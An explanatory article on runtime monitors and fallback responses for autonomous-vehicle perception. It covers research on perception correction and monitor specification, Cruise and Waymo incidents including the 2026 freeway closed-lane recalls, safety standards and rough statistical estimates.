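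They then damaged the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The familiarity check caught all of these errors, but only because it rejected every image. The check on internal features caught errors on 4.7% of images, out of the 81.6% where the network failed. This check depends on the network that the noise has disrupted, so it may fail under the same conditions as the network.

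### Correcting perception instead of raising an alarm

A monitor can also replace a doubtful estimate with a more cautious one. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, built such a system for a car that follows another car in the CARLA simulator. One neural network detects the car ahead and another detects the lane. The system uses their outputs to estimate the distance to the car ahead and the following car's position and heading in the lane. A controller uses these estimates to steer and brake.

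The researchers collected about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values in three hours of simulated driving. They used these pairs to train another network that takes an estimate and returns a range of true situations that could have produced it. During driving, the system picks the riskiest situation in the range and passes it to the controller. For example, if the estimated distance in fog is 30 metres and the range runs from 18 to 34 metres, the car brakes as if the distance were 18 metres.

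Miao and colleagues proved that the car stays safe if three conditions hold:

- The controller is safe when perception is perfect.
- Any action that is safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one.
- The range always contains the true situation.

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With exact positions from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54. With the neural networks alone, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45. In the remaining 12, the true situation was at some point outside the range, so the proof did not apply. The 33 corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the correction did not make the car safe just by driving very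 slowly.

The steering controller made a large difference:

| Steering controller | Failed without correction | Rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The networks and the correction were the same in each row, so a monitor's value depends partly on how well the rest of the system uses its output.

In scenarios outside its training data, the network's range contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, the chance of 100 estimates in a row without one would be about one in 10,000. Misses probably cluster, which would make such streaks more likely, but some of the rescued runs very likely still contained a few. The car can survive some misses, but the proof doesn't cover runs that contain them.

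The 45 failures do not represent ordinary driving, because the researchers searched for extreme weather in which perception broke down. They also used CARLA both to set the correction's ranges and to test them. Real fog may distort the estimates in ways that simulated fog does not, so the true distance could fall outside the range more often. *Fail2Drive* (2026), another set of driving tests in CARLA, warns that robustness in the simulator does not guarantee robustness on the road.

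A monitor trained in simulation can still work on real hardware. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) trained one this way for a humanoid robot, and it detected 89% of failures across 78 trials on the real machine. As far as the published account shows, nobody has yet repeated the perception-correction test on a real car.

### Specifying a monitor in practice

Before a company can build a monitor, it has to specify what the monitor should detect and how often it may be wrong. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about this, eight from industry and two academics with industrial experience. The five companies in the study included a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications firm. The researchers identified 17 difficulties in six groups, some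 of them concerning training data.

Five interviewees had trouble defining what the monitor should measure and where to set the limits. One asked which score would ensure that a classification was correct. Confidence was a particular problem because nobody had established how it related to errors. Confidence did worse than guessing in TRIM's result, which suggests that this worry was justified.

Four interviewees could see only what went into a model and what came out, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details. This is less of an obstacle, at least for the two models Advani and colleagues studied, because their monitors worked just as well using only the outputs.

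Interviewees also mentioned the limited computing power in a car and the correct detections that a monitor throws away. They got little help from safety standards. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, provides failure rates for hardware but not for software.

One interviewee objected to how companies respond to these gaps in the standards. Because they can't show that the model is safe, they rely on a conventional monitor around it, and "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor". The interviewee thought both should contribute to safety. Heyn and colleagues agree and recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which could also make the monitor smaller and less restrictive.

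A calculation supports the objection. Suppose a model misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and tests show that the monitor overlooks one pedestrian in ten. If their errors are independent, the car misses one pedestrian in 10,000 without a warning. But if the model and monitor share weaknesses, and the monitor overlooks nine in ten of the pedestrians the model misses, the car misses nine in 10,000 without a warning, compared with ten in 10,000 if it had no monitor.

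## What the car and its operator do after a warning

A warning makes the car safer only if the car then does something less dangerous than driving on. Engineers call this response the fallback. In less automated cars, the fallback can be to return control to a human driver. A level 4 car cannot rely on a driver, so it usually aims for a "minimal risk condition", which in most cases means stopping, preferably out of the way of traffic.

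### How long each response takes

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a dry freeway when the alarm comes. The figures below assume a friction coefficient of 0.8 for hard braking, a deceleration of 2 m/s² for gentle braking and a lidar that scans ten times a second.

| Response | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simpler detector and wait for three lidar scans | 0.3 s | 9 m |
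| Brake to a stop as hard as the tyres allow | 3.8 s | 57 m |
| Slow gently to 15 m/s | 7.5 s | 169 m |
| Brake gently to a stop | 15 s | 225 m |
| Drive on while a remote worker takes ten seconds to answer | 10 s | 300 m |

Hard braking responds to the danger ahead soonest, but it puts the car at risk of being hit from behind. Slowing shortens the stopping distance more than it might seem to, from 57 metres to 14 once the car is down to 15 m/s. A doubtful alarm can therefore justify slowing even when it would not justify stopping. If a monitor raises a false alarm every 17 minutes, passengers might tolerate a brief drop in speed each time, but not a full stop.

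A remote worker responds too slowly to help with anything immediately ahead, so the car has to slow down or stop before requesting help. The worker may also be wrong, like the one who told a Waymo car in January 2026 that a school bus had no active signals. The company can also restrict where the fleet drives. This may take hours or days, which is too late for the car that gave the warning, but it protects cars that would have driven into the same area later.

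### Handing over to a simpler detector

A car that stops at every alarm is safe but not much use as a taxi. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a design with several steps between normal driving and an emergency stop:

1. Several AI models, working from different sensors, each list the objects around the car.
2. A "function monitor" compares the lists, but only within a safe zone whose size and shape depend on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Disagreements about distant objects don't count.
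3. If one model contradicts the majority, the system drops its output and the car drives on with the others.
4. An "anomaly monitor" searches the camera images for anything unlike the training data. If it raises an alarm, a switch replaces all the AI models with a detector based on geometry.
5. This detector groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car then continues under restrictions or comes to a controlled stop.
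6. If the car cannot resolve the problem, a remote operator takes over control and responsibility for safety. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer the car remotely or send someone to it. The car gets responsibility back only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

Either monitor's alarm also makes the car save its sensor data for retraining.

The geometric detector is not trained on examples, so no object can be outside its training data. It processes an elephant as a cluster of points, like any other object. But it still relies on the lidar, which may get no echo from a black car door, and on fixed rules about size and shape. A person lying in the road does not fit a rule that describes pedestrians as upright cylinders. Water lies flat whether it is shallow or deep, so the detector has no shape to find. It may detect traffic cones as small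 obstacles, but it cannot recognize that a row of them closes a lane.

Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. First, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model assigned it no class. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so the system could not determine which model to drop.

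In the second test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped. The researchers retrained the AI model on the recorded data and repeated the scene. This time the model recognised the person and the monitor did not flag anything, so the ordinary planner now has to stop the car. One repeat is weak evidence that the model would recognise somebody lying elsewhere or at a different angle.

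Aslam and colleagues describe these tests as qualitative and give no rates of missed or false alarms. They tested each monitor separately and had not yet validated the most distinctive part of the design, the automatic switch to the geometric detector.

### When the fallback does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, but it ran her over and stopped with her underneath. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull out of traffic. The car dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change this response.

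Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car. The Cruise car pulled over because its perception system had misjudged what happened, so the fallback failed along with the system it was meant to back up. If moving off with a person underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay put whenever the estimated chance that someone is there exceeds about one in 10,000. After a hard impact, few perception systems could rule out a person underneath with that much confidence.

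Stopping in place also causes problems, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists these shutdowns among the company's software troubles. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed.

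A made-up example shows how quickly such a queue builds up. Suppose 20 workers take 30 seconds over each question, so that together they answer 40 a minute. If 800 cars each ask one question an hour, about 13 questions arrive each minute and the workers have time to spare. In a power cut, each car might need an answer after every five minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 40 a minute, so each car gets an answer once every

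800 / 40 = 20 minutes

The car drives for five minutes and stands still for about 15. A company that staffs its remote centre for an average day will therefore be short of workers when one event affects the whole fleet.

A car that pulls over out of traffic can still cause trouble. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo car that pulled over in an area blocked by cones near a freeway ramp on its way to the depot. Five more robotaxis and several human drivers followed it into the closed road. The only other route led onto the freeway, where Waymo then allowed its cars only with a human driver, so the first car could not take it. Waymo's roadside crew needed up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

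A stopped car can also contribute to a crash without being hit. In a crash report to NHTSA, Waymo said one of its cars had stopped in a traffic lane in California. A passenger car and then an SUV stopped behind it, and a second SUV hit the first SUV.

### Closed freeway lanes

The problem in the incidents that led to Waymo's two freeway recalls of 2026 was that the cars kept driving. Waymo had opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, pointed to construction and police activity as things that can differ on freeways. Waymo therefore knew about both hazards when the service opened.

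In the recall filing that NHTSA published, Waymo lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that police chased through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that the car sped up even though there were signs and lights.

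Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled the 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. Its software update helped cars recognize construction zones and gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Other changes helped identify planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

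In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticised the company for relying on the April measures, which had not prevented the entries in May. The same thing happened in the autumn, this time after a full recall.

Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to correctly recognise freeway lane closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the system's operating area to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

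Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November. By then the interim remedy, which Rivers describes as ending all freeway trips, covered all 4,488 vehicles. Also on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It filed the recall on 19 November and was still working on a final remedy at the end of the month.

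A DMV spokesperson said that three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November and that another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Press reports of the filing put a group of three entries on 9 November, so either there were two such groups or one date is wrong. The date matters because only entries after 6 November can show that the narrower operating area was insufficient.

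Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, but we can infer little from so few about the risk of the next one. Even if 24% of such entries led to a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11.

### A limit that the car has to recognise

A maker can enforce some operating limits without relying on the car's perception. It can ban freeway driving, for example, because the map shows which roads are freeways and the route planner can avoid them. To keep cars out of closed lanes, the company can get lists of planned closures, but the car still has to recognise any closure that isn't listed, and its recognition had failed.

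Let n be the number of closures on the fleet's routes, c the share that the company knows about and avoids, and m the share of the remaining closures that the cars fail to recognise. The expected number of entries is

n · (1 − c) · m

Suppose there are 1,000 closures, the company avoids 90% of them, and the cars fail to recognise 2% of the rest. The fleet then enters two closed lanes. Better lists raise the first percentage and better software lowers the second, but neither is likely to bring the number of closed lanes entered to exactly zero. Closures missing from the lists tend to be sudden ones, caused by a crash or a police operation, for example. These may have fewer signs and cones than planned roadworks, so the cars may do worse on them than on closures in general.

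Removing freeways from the operational design domain keeps Waymo's cars from encountering any freeway closures. It is the only one of Waymo's restrictions that did not depend on knowing about each closure or recognising it. But it gives up the whole freeway service to avoid a small part of it, and it sends the cars onto streets with more junctions and pedestrians, which may increase other risks.

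Between those two choices, a car can respond to a possible closure, as the June update did by making cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. A car needs less evidence to slow for a few cones than to conclude that a lane is closed, but it still has to detect the cones. If it misses them, there is no warning and no fallback begins. The November defect was at least partly a failure of this kind, since cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving.

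### What rules and standards require

Several standards and regulations cover these problems, but they differ in legal force:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Voluntary |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in 2026 | Required for EU approval |
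| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Not yet in force |
| US performance standards for automated driving | In preparation | None yet |

ISO 21448 concerns harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Makers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations, for example by restricting what the system may do. They also have to search for unknown hazardous situations and keep watching for new hazards once cars are in service. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for machine learning, including on the quality of the training data.

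UL 4600, written mainly by Koopman, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The maker also has to track indicators that would reveal a false assumption. For instance, if the argument assumes that a car enters a closed lane at most once in a million freeway miles, the maker has to count entries and miles and revise the argument if the rate is higher.

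None of the three sets a general pass mark for driving, and all leave manufacturers to justify their own targets. Aslam and colleagues see a deeper problem in ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which both assume complete, well-defined requirements even though nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like.

All three standards accept simulation if the maker can justify trusting it, whereas under the European and UN rules the maker has to convince the authorities. The European regulation also requires the car to recognise when it is leaving its ODD and respond safely, and requires manufacturers to report on safety in service. A car may still fail to recognise that it is leaving its ODD, however, and an approval test can include only a few of the ways workers close a lane.

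The United States has no federal test of how well an automated system drives. In September 2025, NHTSA announced three proposals to adapt existing vehicle standards to cars without manual controls, but they concern equipment such as wipers, gear selectors and lamps. Federal oversight therefore depends largely on what happens after cars enter service.

A 2021 order requires companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA. One such report, about a Waymo car that struck a child near a school, led to the federal investigation described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Manufacturers also have to notify the agency of safety defects, even ones they have already repaired. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a recall that Waymo filed over collisions with chains and gates, months after every affected car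 had received new software.

The crash-reporting order would not have captured the closed-lane entries, because none involved a crash. They became known through recall filings, passengers and videos, and a state agency took the cars off the freeways. California can do this because the DMV decides where driverless cars may operate. A year earlier, the DMV had extended Waymo's permitted area to all of the Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

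To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV did not specify a number of tests in its announcement. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters in which the car never enters the closed lane. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. If these cars together met 30 closures a day, the test would take 100 days, and any significant change to the software could restart the count. Testing on simulated closures would be quicker, but matched tests would first have to show that cars that stay out of simulated closed lanes also stay out of real ones.
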